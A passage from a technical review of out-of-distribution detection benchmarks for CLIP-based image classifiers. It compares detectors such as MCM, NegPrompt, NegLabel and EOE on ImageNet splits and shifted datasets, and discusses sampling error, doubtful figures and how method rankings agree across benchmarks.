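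MCM's FPR95 is more than twice as high when ImageNet-20 is the known set. Ming and colleagues don't explain this, but one likely reason is that ImageNet-20 has twice as many class names for an unknown image to match. MCM's average FPR95 was higher with ImageNet-20 even on the standard far-OOD sets, at 2.60% compared with 0.33% for ImageNet-10.

Second, most ImageNet-10 classes have a fairly similar class in ImageNet-20, but several ImageNet-20 classes, such as the starfish and the crocodile, have none in ImageNet-10. Images from these classes are probably easy to reject, so they lower the error rate when ImageNet-20 is the unknown set.

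Which direction is harder depends on the detector as well as the classes. The Mahalanobis detector did much better with ImageNet-20 as the known set than with ImageNet-10.

### More known classes or closer unknown ones

The same paper's results can be used to roughly compare two causes of difficulty, how close the unknown classes are and how many known classes there are. The table gives MCM's FPR95 on the four older far-OOD sets. ImageNet-100 is the random draw of 100 classes, and all the results use the same CLIP model.

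| Known classes | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-10 | 0.12% | 0.29% | 0.88% | 0.04% | 0.33% |
| ImageNet-20 | 1.02% | 2.55% | 4.40% | 2.43% | 2.60% |
| ImageNet-100 | 18.13% | 36.45% | 34.52% | 41.22% | 32.58% |
| ImageNet-1k | 30.91% | 37.59% | 44.69% | 57.77% | 42.74% |

On the far-OOD sets, MCM's FPR95 is 0.33% with ImageNet-10 as the known set, 32.58% with 100 known classes, and 42.74% with 1,000. When ImageNet-20 replaces the far-OOD sets and ImageNet-10 remains the known set, FPR95 is 5.00%. The "hard" test with ten known classes is therefore much easier for MCM than the standard test with 1,000.

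Part of the reason is simply that more names give an unknown image more chances of a false match. Suppose every known class adds the same small, independent chance. An FPR95 of 0.33% with ten classes would become

1 − (1 − 0.0033)^10 = 3.3%

with 100 classes, and 28% with 1,000. The measured figures are higher, especially for 100 classes, so something else must contribute. One possibility is the threshold. When the list includes many similar names, a known image stands out less from the average, and the threshold has to be looser to keep 95% of the known images.

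The variety of the known classes seems to matter more than their number, though. Ming and colleagues also tested MCM on narrower sets of classes, and its average FPR95 on the same far-OOD sets was only 0.08% with 196 models of car, 1.86% with 101 kinds of food, and 7.09% with 200 species of bird. These lists are as long as ImageNet-100 or longer, but each covers a single subject. A photograph of a forest doesn't resemble any model of car, but a random list of 100 ImageNet classes may well include something that lives or stands in a forest.

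Labelling errors in the far-OOD sets probably also account for some of the increase. With 1,000 known classes, some of the images counted as wrongly accepted by MCM may actually show a known class, but few would show one of the ten in ImageNet-10.

Better detectors reduce the effect of a longer class list but don't remove it. *Not All Layers Are Equal* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and Ranasinghe, 2026) introduces Voyager, a detector that trains a small network to select which of CLIP's internal layers to use for scoring each image. Voyager's average FPR95 was 12.46% with ImageNet-100 and 18.86% with ImageNet-1k, a gap of 6.4 points, compared with 10.2 for MCM.

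### How NegPrompt and CLIPN represent "not a dog"

MCM has no text to represent an image of something outside the list of known classes. NegPrompt and CLIPN add such text for each known class, with a meaning close to "not a dog" for the class "dog". CLIPN uses a second text network, trained on a large collection of images and captions to represent the absence of a class. NegPrompt keeps CLIP's networks unchanged and learns only a few vectors that replace words in the prompt.

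To train NegPrompt, Li and colleagues first learn a positive prompt to replace "a photo of a". They then freeze it and learn two negative prompts, which they combine with every class name. Training pushes the negative prompts away from the known images but keeps them near the positive prompts, since a prompt far from everything would be useless. It also pushes the two negative prompts apart so they don't duplicate each other.

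At test time, the negative prompts compete with the positive ones in the softmax:

S = max_i exp(s_i/τ) / [Σ_j exp(s_j/τ) + Σ_l Σ_j exp(n_{l,j}/τ)]

Here s_j is the image's similarity to the positive prompt for class j, and n_{l,j} is its similarity to negative prompt l for that class. Consider a made-up example with a temperature of 0.01 and only two prompts, one positive and one negative, both for "dog". A dog photograph with similarities of 0.28 to the positive prompt and 0.24 to the negative one scores 1/(1 + e^−4) = 0.98. A wolf photograph with similarities of 0.25 and 0.26 scores 1/(1 + e) = 0.27. Without the negative prompt, both would score 1, because the positive prompt would be the only one.

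### Scores on Splits 1 to 4

The table gives Li and colleagues' results on the four splits. The first three are P1, P2 and P3. Each cell shows FPR95 followed by AUROC, in percent. Energy is an older score, the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of all the logits, which here are CLIP's similarities. The last row gives the average over the four far-OOD sets with all 1,000 classes known.

| Test | Known classes | MCM | CLIPN | Energy | NegPrompt |
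|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split-1 | 116 | 9.17 / 97.93 | 2.07 / 99.38 | 0.46 / 99.88 | 0.62 / 99.85 |
| Split-2 | 30 | 56.40 / 88.10 | 10.55 / 97.77 | 8.40 / 98.18 | 7.60 / 98.54 |
| Split-3 | 151 | 33.05 / 90.34 | 36.85 / 90.03 | 35.02 / 90.65 | 22.89 / 93.89 |
| Split-4 | 100 | 4.73 / 98.72 | 4.68 / 98.83 | 2.83 / 99.36 | 1.60 / 99.57 |
| Average of the splits | | 25.83 / 93.77 | 13.53 / 96.50 | 11.68 / 97.02 | 8.18 / 97.96 |
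| Standard far-OOD sets | 1,000 | 42.74 / 90.76 | 31.10 / 93.10 | 54.80 / 88.48 | 23.01 / 94.81 |

All four detectors did better on average on the "hard" splits than on the standard test. Li and colleagues attribute this mainly to the smaller number of known classes, but that can't fully explain the results, because Split-2 has the fewest known classes and MCM did worse on it than on the other splits or the standard test. CLIPN also did worse on Split-3 than on the standard test.

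MCM's poor result on Split-2 comes from its softmax. Li and colleagues also tested MaxLogit, which uses the highest similarity directly, and its FPR95 was 8.69% instead of 56.40%. Adding the same amount c to every similarity leaves the softmax unchanged:

exp((s_i + c)/τ) / Σ_j exp((s_j + c)/τ) = exp(s_i/τ) / Σ_j exp(s_j/τ)

All 30 known classes in Split-2 are hunting dogs. Suppose a photograph of a foxhound has a similarity of 0.30 to its own breed name and 0.27 to the other 29, while a photograph of a bison has 0.20 to one breed name and 0.17 to the rest. MCM gives both images the same score. Unlike MaxLogit and Energy, it discards the most useful evidence here, which is that the foxhound looks like a dog and the bison doesn't.

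On a varied list of classes, the softmax can help instead. Ming and colleagues found that removing the softmax raised the average FPR95 from 2.60% to 13.93% when the known classes were ImageNet-20, and from 42.74% to 69.08% when they were ImageNet-1k. On Split-3, which is also varied, MCM and MaxLogit are nearly level at 33.05% and 34.34%. The best score therefore depends on whether the known classes share a subject.

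Split-2 also tests whether a detector does more than recognise dogs, because 400 of its 2,750 unknown test images show toy dogs. NegPrompt accepted about 209 unknown images in all, so it rejected at least 191 of the toy dogs. MaxLogit accepted about 239, so it rejected at least 161. The breed names CLIP learned in training probably help both methods reject toy dogs.

NegPrompt's advantage looks smaller when the comparison includes the simple scores. Without any training, MaxLogit had an average FPR95 of 11.55% and an AUROC of 97.06% over the four splits, compared with 8.18% and 97.96% for NegPrompt. NegPrompt's clearest gain over MaxLogit is on Split-3, where its AUROC is almost three points higher. Learning positive prompts alone gave an average FPR95 of 24.14%, hardly better than MCM, so the negative prompts account for most of NegPrompt's gain over MCM.

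The negative prompts also work for classes that were not in the training data, because they can take any class name. Li and colleagues trained NegPrompt on images from only 10% of the known classes and then supplied the names of the others. The average AUROC fell by 1.5 points, but on Split-2, where 10% means three breeds, FPR95 rose from 7.60% to 19.89%.

### Two doubtful figures in the split results

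NegPrompt's FPR95 of 22.89% on Split-3 may be a copying error. Li and colleagues report the same FPR95 for NegPrompt on SUN, one of the standard far-OOD sets. The version trained on 10% of the classes also has identical FPR95s on SUN and Split-3, at 26.92%, and two such matches are unlikely to be coincidences. Other settings of NegPrompt gave between 22.93% and 26.01% on SUN, so 22.89% is probably the SUN result. The AUROCs for the two sets don't match, so the Split-3 AUROC of 93.89% is safer to use.

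A different figure in the same table is mathematically impossible. LoCoOp, a method that learns prompts using small regions of each image, has an FPR95 of 41.44% and an AUROC of 98.83% on Split-4. At the threshold for FPR95, 5% of known images score below the threshold and 41.44% of unknown images score above it. Every pair of one such known image and one such unknown image is in the wrong order, so AUROC can be at most

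1 − 0.05 × 0.4144 = 97.93%.

At least one of the two figures must be wrong. The decimal point may be misplaced, since an FPR95 of 4.144% would be consistent with the AUROC. That value would also lower LoCoOp's average FPR95 over the four splits from 34.15% to about 24.8%, making it roughly level with MCM instead of clearly worse.

### Later detectors on ImageNet-10 and ImageNet-20

Most later work on this pair also gives CLIP text for the unknown classes. Cao, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, asked GPT-3.5 to name three classes that look like each known one. Their detector, EOE, applies a softmax over the known and suggested classes together. Its score is the highest probability of a known class minus a quarter of the highest probability of a suggested class.

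The suggestions don't have to include the actual unknown class. In one example from Cao and colleagues, photographs of steam locomotives matched "submarine", a suggested name, better than any known class, which was enough to reject them. Visual similarity still mattered. With ImageNet-10 as the known classes, FPR95 was 4.2% when the prompt asked for similar classes and 5.3% when it asked for unrelated or dissimilar ones, slightly worse than MCM's 5.0%.

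Cao and colleagues also gave CLIP the true names of the unknown classes, which no real detector would have. FPR95 fell to 0.20% in both directions, or two wrongly accepted images out of 1,000 and one out of 500. This confirms that CLIP can distinguish a wolf from a dog if "wolf" is among the names it is given. Almost all of this benchmark's remaining difficulty comes from not knowing which names to add.

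Finer splits are harder. When Cao and colleagues treated half of the 200 bird species as known and half as unknown, FPR95 was 74.74% for EOE and 61.23% with the true names of the unknown classes. For car models, FPR95 with the true names was 58.31%. CLIP itself is poor at distinguishing these bird species and car models, but it separates the classes in ImageNet-10 and ImageNet-20 with little difficulty.

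The benchmark's design favors EOE somewhat, because Ming and colleagues chose ImageNet-20 for its similarity to ImageNet-10, and EOE uses a prompt for generating similar classes. Cao and colleagues use other prompts when the unknown classes are distant or very fine-grained, and they acknowledge that choosing a prompt this way assumes the user knows which kind to expect.

*Conjugated Semantic Pool Improves OOD Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Gao and Xu, 2024) builds on NegLabel, a detector that takes thousands of words from WordNet and uses those least similar to the known classes as labels for unknown classes. The new version, CSP, adds labels that combine an adjective with a broad category, such as "white creature" or "valuable item". Such a label can match images of many different things, including a white peacock when "white peacock" isn't one of the labels.

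LogitGap, from Liang and colleagues, adds no text. It averages the gaps between the highest logit and the next few:

S = [1/(N − 1)] Σ_{j=2..N} (z′_1 − z′_j)

Here z′_1 is the highest logit, z′_2 the second highest, and so on. The standard version sets N to 20% of the number of known classes. For ImageNet-10, N = 2, so the score is the gap between the two highest logits. If N covered all the classes, LogitGap would rank images almost the same way as MCM at a temperature of 1. LogitGap therefore differs from MCM mainly by ignoring class names that fit the image badly.

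ANTS (2026) uses a multimodal language model to describe test images that are probably from unknown classes and to suggest names similar to those of the known classes. It uses both the descriptions and the names as text to represent the unknown classes. Like TINS, ANTS learns from the test images during testing, so its score may depend on the mix of images in the test.

The next table compares FPR95 for each detector with the MCM result reported alongside it.

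| Detector | MCM, ImageNet-10 known | Detector, ImageNet-10 known | MCM, ImageNet-20 known | Detector, ImageNet-20 known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EOE | 5.00% | 4.20% | 17.40% | 13.93% |
| CSP | 6.00% | 3.30% | 13.04% | 3.40% |
| LogitGap | 6.40% | 3.80% | 22.60% | 14.00% |
| ANTS | 5.00% | 2.00% | 17.40% | 8.90% |

AUROC is between 99.0% and 99.6% for all four detectors with ImageNet-10 known, and between 98.1% and 98.8% with ImageNet-20 known. A second version of LogitGap, which chooses N using a few known images and artificial unknown ones, has an FPR95 of 3.00% and 14.20%, respectively.

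### One method, four different scores

MCM's reported results differ between papers by more than many methods improve on it. With ImageNet-20 as the known classes, its FPR95 is 12.91% in Ming and colleagues' paper, 13.04% in Chen and colleagues' comparison, 17.40% in Cao and colleagues' and 22.60% in Liang and colleagues'. All four used the same size of CLIP model. MCM involves no training or randomness, so the same model, images and prompts should give the same result.

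This makes comparisons across papers unreliable. EOE and LogitGap both improve on MCM in their own papers, but with ImageNet-20 as the in-distribution dataset, their FPR95 is about one percentage point worse than what Ming et al. originally reported for MCM.

None of the papers explains the discrepancy. Differences in prompts, class names or copies of the CLIP model could contribute. The mismatch in the printed list of ImageNet-20 could also contribute. It matters mainly when ImageNet-20 is the known set, which is also when the results disagree most. Each ImageNet-20 class makes up exactly 5% of the known images. If one class had the wrong name and scored badly, its images could make up the whole 5% that the threshold rejects, which would lower the threshold for every other class.

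The test images may differ as well. With 500 unknown images, FPR95 in a single test can only be a multiple of 0.2 points. 17.40% and 22.60% are multiples of 0.2, but 12.91% isn't, so Ming and colleagues probably used a different number of images or averaged several results.

### Sampling error with 500 and 1,000 images

Sampling error also limits comparisons made with an identical setup. For a fixed threshold, the standard error of FPR95 is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the FPR95 and n is the number of unknown images. For MCM, this is 0.7 points on an FPR95 of 5.00% with ImageNet-10 known, and 1.5 points on 12.91% with ImageNet-20 known. Estimating the threshold from the known images adds more error. If the scores of known and unknown images form two bell curves of equal width, the total standard errors rise to about 1.2 and 2.1 points.

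By this measure, EOE's gains over MCM, 0.8 and 3.5 points, are within the noise. With ImageNet-20 known, CSP, LogitGap and ANTS gain between 8.5 and 9.6 points over MCM, which is more than twice the standard error of the difference, even if the two results being compared are treated as independent. With ImageNet-10 known, they gain about three points, which is borderline. The three detectors differ from one another by less than two points, which isn't enough to rank them.

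Treating two detectors' results as independent is too cautious when both were tested on the same images. The strength of the evidence then depends on how many images they disagree on. With ImageNet-10 known, MCM wrongly accepted 50 images and EOE 42. If MCM alone accepted eight images and EOE alone accepted none, the evidence that EOE is better would be fairly good. If MCM alone accepted 20 and EOE alone accepted 12, the difference would still be eight images, but with a standard error of about √(20 + 12) = 5.7, the evidence would be weak. The papers report only totals, so readers can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

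The small number of classes is a more serious limitation than the number of images. A detector that accepted every image of one unknown class and rejected all the others would have an FPR95 of 5% with ImageNet-10 known and 10% with ImageNet-20 known. CSP's improvement over NegLabel with ImageNet-20 known, from 11.60% to 3.40%, is one of the largest in these papers. The difference is 41 images, fewer than the 50 in a single class. The improvement could be real for these ten unknown classes and still be weak evidence of an improvement on similar classes in general. Reporting the errors for each class would show how widely the gain is spread across the ten.

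### Are the splits saturated?

Noda and colleagues claim that scores on ImageNet-10/20 and the ImageNet-protocol are too high to tell methods apart, and this is true of some of the splits.

Split-1 is nearly saturated. Energy accepted about 38 of its 8,300 unknown images, and NegPrompt accepted about 51. The 50 muzzle photographs, many of which probably show dogs, could account for most of the remaining errors. Split-4 is also nearly saturated, with an AUROC of 99.57% for NegPrompt.

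The claim is mostly right for ImageNet-10 and ImageNet-20. AUROC has little room left to improve, and there are too few classes to separate the best methods reliably. With ImageNet-20 known, FPR95 still ranges from 3.40% to 14.00% among the later detectors, but disagreement over MCM's score makes that range hard to interpret. High scores on this pair don't carry over to harder tests. ANTS has an AUROC of 99.56% with ImageNet-10 known, but only 82.15% on the near-OOD sets of OpenOOD v1.5.

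On **Split-2**, the best AUROC is 98.54%, but the FPR95 of 7.60% leaves some room for improvement. The toy dogs may account for many of these false positives.

The claim is wrong for Split-3, at least on Li and colleagues' results. The best AUROC was 93.89%, and the lowest FPR95 was LoCoOp's 27.79%, excluding two doubtful figures for NegPrompt (22.89% and 26.92%). With 8,200 unknown images, sampling error is at most about half a percentage point for a fixed threshold, so the split can still distinguish between methods.

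The room for improvement is probably larger than 93.89% suggests. Only 48 of Split-3's 164 unknown classes share a superclass with known ones. If NegPrompt reached an AUROC of 98.5% on the other 116, its average on the 48 would be

(164 × 93.89% − 116 × 98.5%) / 48 = 82.7%.

The 98.5% is a guess based on NegPrompt's results on the other splits. If it is about right, NegPrompt does roughly as well on the close classes of Split-3 as recent detectors do on the standard near-OOD sets. Some of the remaining errors, such as those on the notebook class, may be unavoidable.

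## Whether method rankings agree across split and standard benchmarks

Split and standard benchmarks can rank the same detectors very differently. In the main comparison involving ImageNet-X, the detector that did best on the standard far-OOD sets came eighth out of nine on the split. Rankings on ImageNet-10 and ImageNet-20 agree much better with those on the standard sets, at least for the few methods tested on both.

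### Nine detectors on three benchmarks

Noda and colleagues ran nine CLIP-based detectors on ImageNet-X, which puts classes with the same WordNet parent on opposite sides of the split. They also ran them on two pooled groups of standard datasets. The "common-OOD" group contains iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O. The "hard-OOD" group contains SSB-hard and NINCO, with about 90% of its images coming from SSB-hard.

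Five of the detectors are zero-shot. One of them, GL-MCM, extends MCM by also comparing the class names with separate regions of the image. The four few-shot detectors learn prompts from a few images of each known class. CoOp, LoCoOp and NegPrompt were trained on 16 images per class, but IDPrompt was trained on only one because its training takes a lot of compute. The table gives AUROC, with each method's rank in brackets.

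| Method | Type | Common-OOD | Hard-OOD | ImageNet-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | zero-shot | 90.52% (8) | 63.72% (8) | 74.32% (6) |
| GL-MCM | zero-shot | 92.08% (7) | 67.43% (7) | 75.36% (5) |
| NegLabel | zero-shot | 94.83% (1) | 70.44% (3) | 72.15% (8) |
| EOE | zero-shot | 93.11% (4) | 67.85% (4) | 77.07% (3) |
| CLIPN | zero-shot | 93.76% (2) | 82.51% (1) | 77.08% (2) |
| CoOp | few-shot | 92.38% (6) | 67.54% (6) | 76.63% (4) |
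| LoCoOp | few-shot | 93.49% (3) | 67.77% (5) | 73.74% (7) |
| NegPrompt | few-shot | 92.73% (5) | 76.91% (2) | 80.95% (1) |
| IDPrompt | few-shot | 90.35% (9) | 60.43% (9) | 67.42% (9) |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and around 0 for unrelated ones. For n methods, where d is the difference between a method's two ranks,

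ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / [n(n² − 1)].

Between common-OOD and ImageNet-X, the squared differences in the order of the table are 4, 4, 49, 1, 0, 4, 16, 16 and 0. They add up to 94, so

ρ = 1 − (6 × 94) / (9 × 80) = 0.22.

Between hard-OOD and ImageNet-X, the squared rank differences for the nine methods are 4, 4, 25, 1, 1, 4, 4, 1 and 0. These add up to 44, which gives a Spearman correlation of ρ = 0.63. Rankings on the two standard groups agree more closely, with ρ = 0.85.

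Nine methods are too few to estimate these correlations precisely. The rough 95% intervals run from −0.5 to 0.8 for common-OOD and from −0.1 to 0.9 for hard-OOD, so the data don't show that hard-OOD predicts ImageNet-X better than common-OOD does. Removing one method, NegLabel, raises the correlations to 0.55 and 0.83, respectively.

Some individual reversals are much clearer. NegLabel is 2.1 points ahead of NegPrompt on common-OOD but 8.8 points behind it on ImageNet-X. With 25,000 test images on each side of the split, the sampling error of an ImageNet-X score is only about 0.2 points if the images are independent, though dividing the classes differently could change the scores by more than that. CLIPN and EOE are only 0.01 points apart on ImageNet-X, which is too close to rank them.

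### Why NegLabel drops

NegLabel's list of WordNet words probably explains much of its fall. The method keeps the words least similar to the known class names, so the list will tend to leave out close relatives of those classes.

Rozumnyi and colleagues tested the effect of the word list on their 655 mislabelled ImageNet images. They kept NegLabel's scoring formula, changed only the words, and averaged FPR95 over eight image-text models. The average was 74.6% with the WordNet words, 58.6% with a language model's suggestions of about 20 close relatives per known class, and 13.8% with the true names of the unknown classes. Adding the WordNet words to the close relatives made almost no difference.

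The word list used in the ImageNet-X test may have made NegLabel's problem worse. Noda and colleagues reused the list from earlier work. If it came from the standard ImageNet test, its makers had picked words unlike all 1,000 ImageNet-1k class names, including the 500 that are unknown in ImageNet-X. The list would then leave out the names that would have helped NegLabel.

The results of Rozumnyi and colleagues fit this explanation. Their unknown classes lie outside ImageNet-1k, so the WordNet list could include some of them. With a CLIP model the same size as the one Noda and colleagues used, NegLabel had an FPR95 of 80.2%, compared with 87.0% for the best of seven detectors without extra words. On ImageNet-X, NegLabel did worse than plain MCM. Making a new list from the 500 known names would show how much of the drop comes from the method itself.

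### Other differences between the benchmarks

Score levels in the table are not comparable across benchmarks. MCM's AUROC is 63.72% on hard-OOD and 74.32% on ImageNet-X, but the difference doesn't show that ImageNet-X has more distant unknown classes. ImageNet-X has 500 known classes instead of 1,000, and having fewer known classes tends to raise scores by itself.

The number of known classes can affect rankings too. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, drew random subsets of ImageNet's classes and kept the unknown images fixed. As the number of known classes grew, MaxLogit fell further behind MCM. A change of ranking between the standard test and ImageNet-X could therefore come partly from halving the class list rather than from the closeness of the unknown classes.

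Noda and colleagues also varied EOE's prompt by benchmark, following the method's recommendations. They used a prompt for broad, distant categories on common-OOD and a prompt for fine-grained categories on the other benchmarks.

### Better agreement on ImageNet-10 and ImageNet-20

In *Beyond Raw Similarity*, Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2026) tested six methods on both the four older far-OOD sets and the ImageNet-10/20 pair. Their own detector, MM-Log, uses the original CLIP and a copy adapted to the known classes, and adds up the similarities between the image and text features of both. An image that the adapted copy wrongly matches to a known class must also match in the original CLIP to get a high score. SCT and FA also train on the known classes, and IDLike is the method that Noda and colleagues call IDPrompt.

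| Method | Far-OOD, 1,000 known classes | ImageNet-10/20, average of both directions |
|---|---|---|
| MM-Log | 95.72% (1) | 98.78% (2) |
| NegLabel | 94.21% (2) | 98.84% (1) |
| FA | 93.25% (3) | 98.25% (3) |
| IDLike | 91.93% (4) | 97.64% (4) |
| LoCoOp | 91.59% (5) | 92.55% (6) |
| SCT | 91.32% (6) | 94.64% (5) |

Only two neighbouring pairs of methods swap places between the two rankings, and the rank correlation is 0.89. But the comparison covers only six methods, even fewer than the ImageNet-X comparison, and one of them is the paper's own. Tamang and colleagues also copied NegLabel's far-OOD scores from its original paper instead of running it again. The top two methods' scores on ImageNet-10/20 are too close to tell which is better.

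Method rankings on ImageNet-10/20 agree with those on standard benchmarks more closely than rankings on ImageNet-X do. The choice of methods can't fully explain this, because both studies include NegLabel and LoCoOp. NegLabel beat LoCoOp by more than six points on ImageNet-10/20 but lost to it by 1.6 points on ImageNet-X. Many unknown classes in ImageNet-10/20 are far from every known class. NegLabel also relies on a list of words dissimilar to the known class names, and with only 10 or 20 known classes, that list can include more names of other animals and vehicles. NegLabel's weakness on unknown classes that resemble known ones would therefore matter less on ImageNet-10/20.

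Method rankings on the ImageNet-protocol only partly match those on standard benchmarks. When Li and colleagues tested their four splits, Energy had the lowest AUROC of four detectors on the standard far-OOD sets but the highest on Split-1, which has dogs as the known classes. NegPrompt ranked first on both the standard sets and Split-3, which has a mixture of known classes.

De la Jara and colleagues explain this kind of reversal by two properties of an image. Its "level" is its highest similarity to any known class name, and its "sharpness" is how far that similarity exceeds the average over all the known names. MaxLogit uses the level, while MCM uses almost only the sharpness. The level is more useful when the known classes share a subject, as the hunting dogs of Split-2 do, and sharpness is more useful when the classes are varied. Switching from varied known classes to a single subject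 can therefore reverse a ranking even if the unknown classes are no closer to the known ones.

### The evidence that detectors react to the source of an image

Noda and colleagues took both the known and unknown images in ImageNet-X from one dataset because Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) had found, in *ImageNet-OOD*, that detectors were more sensitive to covariate shift than to semantic shift. Yang and colleagues built a set of 31,807 unknown images in 637 classes from ImageNet-21K, so the known and unknown images went through the same collection process.

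Yang and colleagues removed the ImageNet-1k classes and everything directly above or below them in WordNet. They also removed all living things, because WordNet sorts them inconsistently and, for example, doesn't place the known class "cattle" under "herbivore". They spent 20 hours choosing classes by hand, leaving out pairs that people can hardly tell apart, such as violin and viola, and another six hours checking the images. The resulting set, ImageNet-OOD, is a good test of semantic shift with little covariate shift, but it contains no animals and no near-identical classes, so it can't be used to test how a detector handles wolves when dogs are known.

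They tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1k. The table gives average AUROCs. In the last column, the known images are black-and-white sketches of ImageNet-1k classes and the unknown images are the photographs in ImageNet-OOD.

| Detector | ImageNet-1k against OpenImage-O | ImageNet-1k against ImageNet-OOD | Sketches against ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 84.6% | 79.8% | 46.4% |
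| Largest logit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 41.0% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% | 39.9% |
| Largest cosine similarity | 85.8% | 80.7% | 38.0% |
| ViM (features and logits combined) | 88.9% | 79.8% | 31.8% |
| ASH-B (edited activations) | 90.1% | 79.5% | 41.8% |
| ReAct (edited activations) | 82.7% | 63.4% | 36.9% |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0% | 64.8% | 30.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.0% | 59.3% | 26.3% |

On OpenImage-O, whose images come from outside ImageNet, ASH-B beats the softmax baseline by 5.5 points. On ImageNet-OOD, it is 0.3 points behind. Yang and colleagues say the largest improvement over the baseline on ImageNet-OOD is 0.7 points, from the largest-logit method, but their table shows the cosine method 0.9 points ahead. The six best detectors on ImageNet-OOD are within 1.2 points of each other, so their order means little. The same three detectors rank last on both benchmarks.

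This shrinkage alone doesn't prove that the earlier gains came from covariate shift, because OpenImage-O and ImageNet-OOD also differ in which classes they contain and how close those classes are to the known ones.

The sketches give more direct evidence. A sketch of a known class should count as known, but every detector had an AUROC below 50%, meaning that it usually gave a photograph of an unknown object a higher "known" score than a sketch of a known one. The softmax baseline came closest to 50%, and the more elaborate detectors were all more likely to reject the sketches.

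Yang and colleagues also compared ImageNet-OOD with ImageNet-R, which shows known classes as paintings, toys and other renditions. They measured each image's distance to the nearest ImageNet-1k image in the features of a separate network. At similar distances, Energy, ViM and ReAct were significantly better at flagging ImageNet-R images than ImageNet-OOD images, although only ImageNet-OOD shows new classes. The comparison depends on whether that network's distances are comparable for changes of style and changes of subject.

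Another test applied the detectors to networks with random weights. Such a network has learned no classes, so a detector should score close to 50%, and the detectors did so on ImageNet-OOD. But they tended to flag blurred images as unknown and accept noisy ones as known, so simple image statistics can change the scores even when the network is untrained.

The largest logit's small gain over the softmax baseline on ImageNet-OOD came from known images that the classifier had labelled wrongly. It gave these images higher scores than the baseline did, which OOD detection counts as a success, but ranked the unknown images almost exactly the same way. When Yang and colleagues instead tested how well the detectors flagged every image the classifier got wrong, including known ones, the baseline scored 86.9% and the largest logit 84.1%.

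These experiments support using a shared source, but they tested ordinary classifiers, not the CLIP-based methods in the ImageNet-X comparison. The evidence on those CLIP-based methods comes from adding covariate shift to ImageNet-X.

### Adding covariate shift to both sides

ImageNet-FS-X adds three variants of ImageNet to ImageNet-X: newly collected photographs (ImageNet-V2), renditions such as paintings (ImageNet-R), and images with noise, blur and similar damage (ImageNet-C). Both the in-distribution and out-of-distribution sets include these variants, so a detector doesn't score better by rejecting every painting.

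Wilds-FS-X, also from Noda and colleagues, applies the same idea to two collections of real-world images: photographs from automatic wildlife cameras (iWildCam) and satellite images (FMoW). The table gives AUROC on all these tests.

| Method | ImageNet-X | ImageNet-FS-X | Drop in points | iWildCam | FMoW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 74.32% | 68.83% | 5.5 | 76.42% | 52.80% |
| GL-MCM | 75.36% | 70.79% | 4.6 | 72.46% | 52.85% |
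| NegLabel | 72.15% | 68.50% | 3.7 | 78.74% | 53.73% |
| EOE | 77.07% | 71.76% | 5.3 | 62.71% | 55.45% |
| CLIPN | 77.08% | 69.81% | 7.3 | 61.60% | 55.89% |
| CoOp | 76.63% | 69.41% | 7.2 | 71.35% | 56.44% |
| LoCoOp | 73.74% | 68.40% | 5.3 | 65.50% | 55.99% |
| NegPrompt | 80.95% | 75.14% | 5.8 | 57.62% | 56.33% |
| IDPrompt | 67.42% | 62.28% | 5.1 | 60.18% | 51.37% |

Covariate shift lowers every score. The damaged images are the hardest, with AUROCs more than 20% below those on the original photographs.

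Noda and colleagues conclude that few-shot methods lose more because their training makes them depend on the style of the training images. The averages support this only weakly, since the four few-shot methods drop by 5.9 points on average and the five zero-shot methods by 5.3, and CLIPN, a zero-shot method, drops the most. The results for each altered version are stronger evidence. Zero-shot methods did about equally well on the new photographs and the renditions, whereas CoOp and NegPrompt did noticeably worse on the renditions, as one would expect if training on ordinary photographs had made them more dependent on that style.

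The ranking of methods is nearly the same as on ImageNet-X, with a correlation of 0.90. Some of this agreement comes from shared images. Half of the in-distribution images and half of the out-of-distribution images are the original ImageNet-X photographs, so a quarter of the image pairs used to compute each AUROC are the same in both tests.

Whether MCM or NegLabel is more robust to covariate shift in the known images seems to depend on how close the unknown classes are. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports results with altered versions of ImageNet as the known images and four other datasets, with distant classes, as the unknown ones. MCM got much worse, and NegLabel far outperformed it. On ImageNet-FS-X, the two are almost level.

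### Wildlife cameras and satellite images

The iWildCam test has 91 known animal species, chosen at random. The other 90 species are unknown, as are photographs with no animal in them. Some photographs come from camera locations not in the training data. FMoW has 62 types of building and land use, split at random into 31 known and 31 unknown, and some of its images come from different years than the training data.

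Methods rank differently on ImageNet-X and iWildCam. NegPrompt drops from first on ImageNet-X to last on iWildCam, while NegLabel rises from eighth to first. The rank correlation between the two benchmarks is −0.43, and between common-OOD and iWildCam it is 0.12. With nine methods, neither correlation is clearly different from zero, but ImageNet-X and common-OOD wouldn't have helped much in choosing a detector for iWildCam.

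A high score on iWildCam may not mean that a detector can recognise new species, either. Without training images, CLIP names the correct known species in only 8% of photographs from familiar locations and 15% from new ones. Detectors built on CLIP, such as MCM and NegLabel, therefore probably don't separate known species from unknown ones by recognising them. One other possible explanation is that they reject many of the empty photographs just by detecting that there is no animal. Reporting results on the empty photographs separately would show whether this explains the high scores.

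Training CoOp on 16 images per species raised its accuracy in classifying known species to about 41% at both kinds of location, but its AUROC for detecting unknown species was five points below MCM's.

On FMoW, all nine methods have AUROCs between 51% and 57%, barely better than guessing. The correlation with ImageNet-X is 0.62, but ranking methods that all perform this poorly has little practical use.

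*Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* also includes satellite images, with very different results. De la Jara and colleagues tested seven detectors on 17 sets of known classes, all with the same CLIP model. The unknown images came from the standard ImageNet benchmarks for most of these sets, including the satellite collection EuroSAT, but CIFAR-100 had its own unknown sets. The table gives FPR95 for five of the detectors.

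| Known classes | MCM | MaxLogit | Energy | Mahalanobis | NegLabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 61% | 75% | 97% | 96% | 47% |
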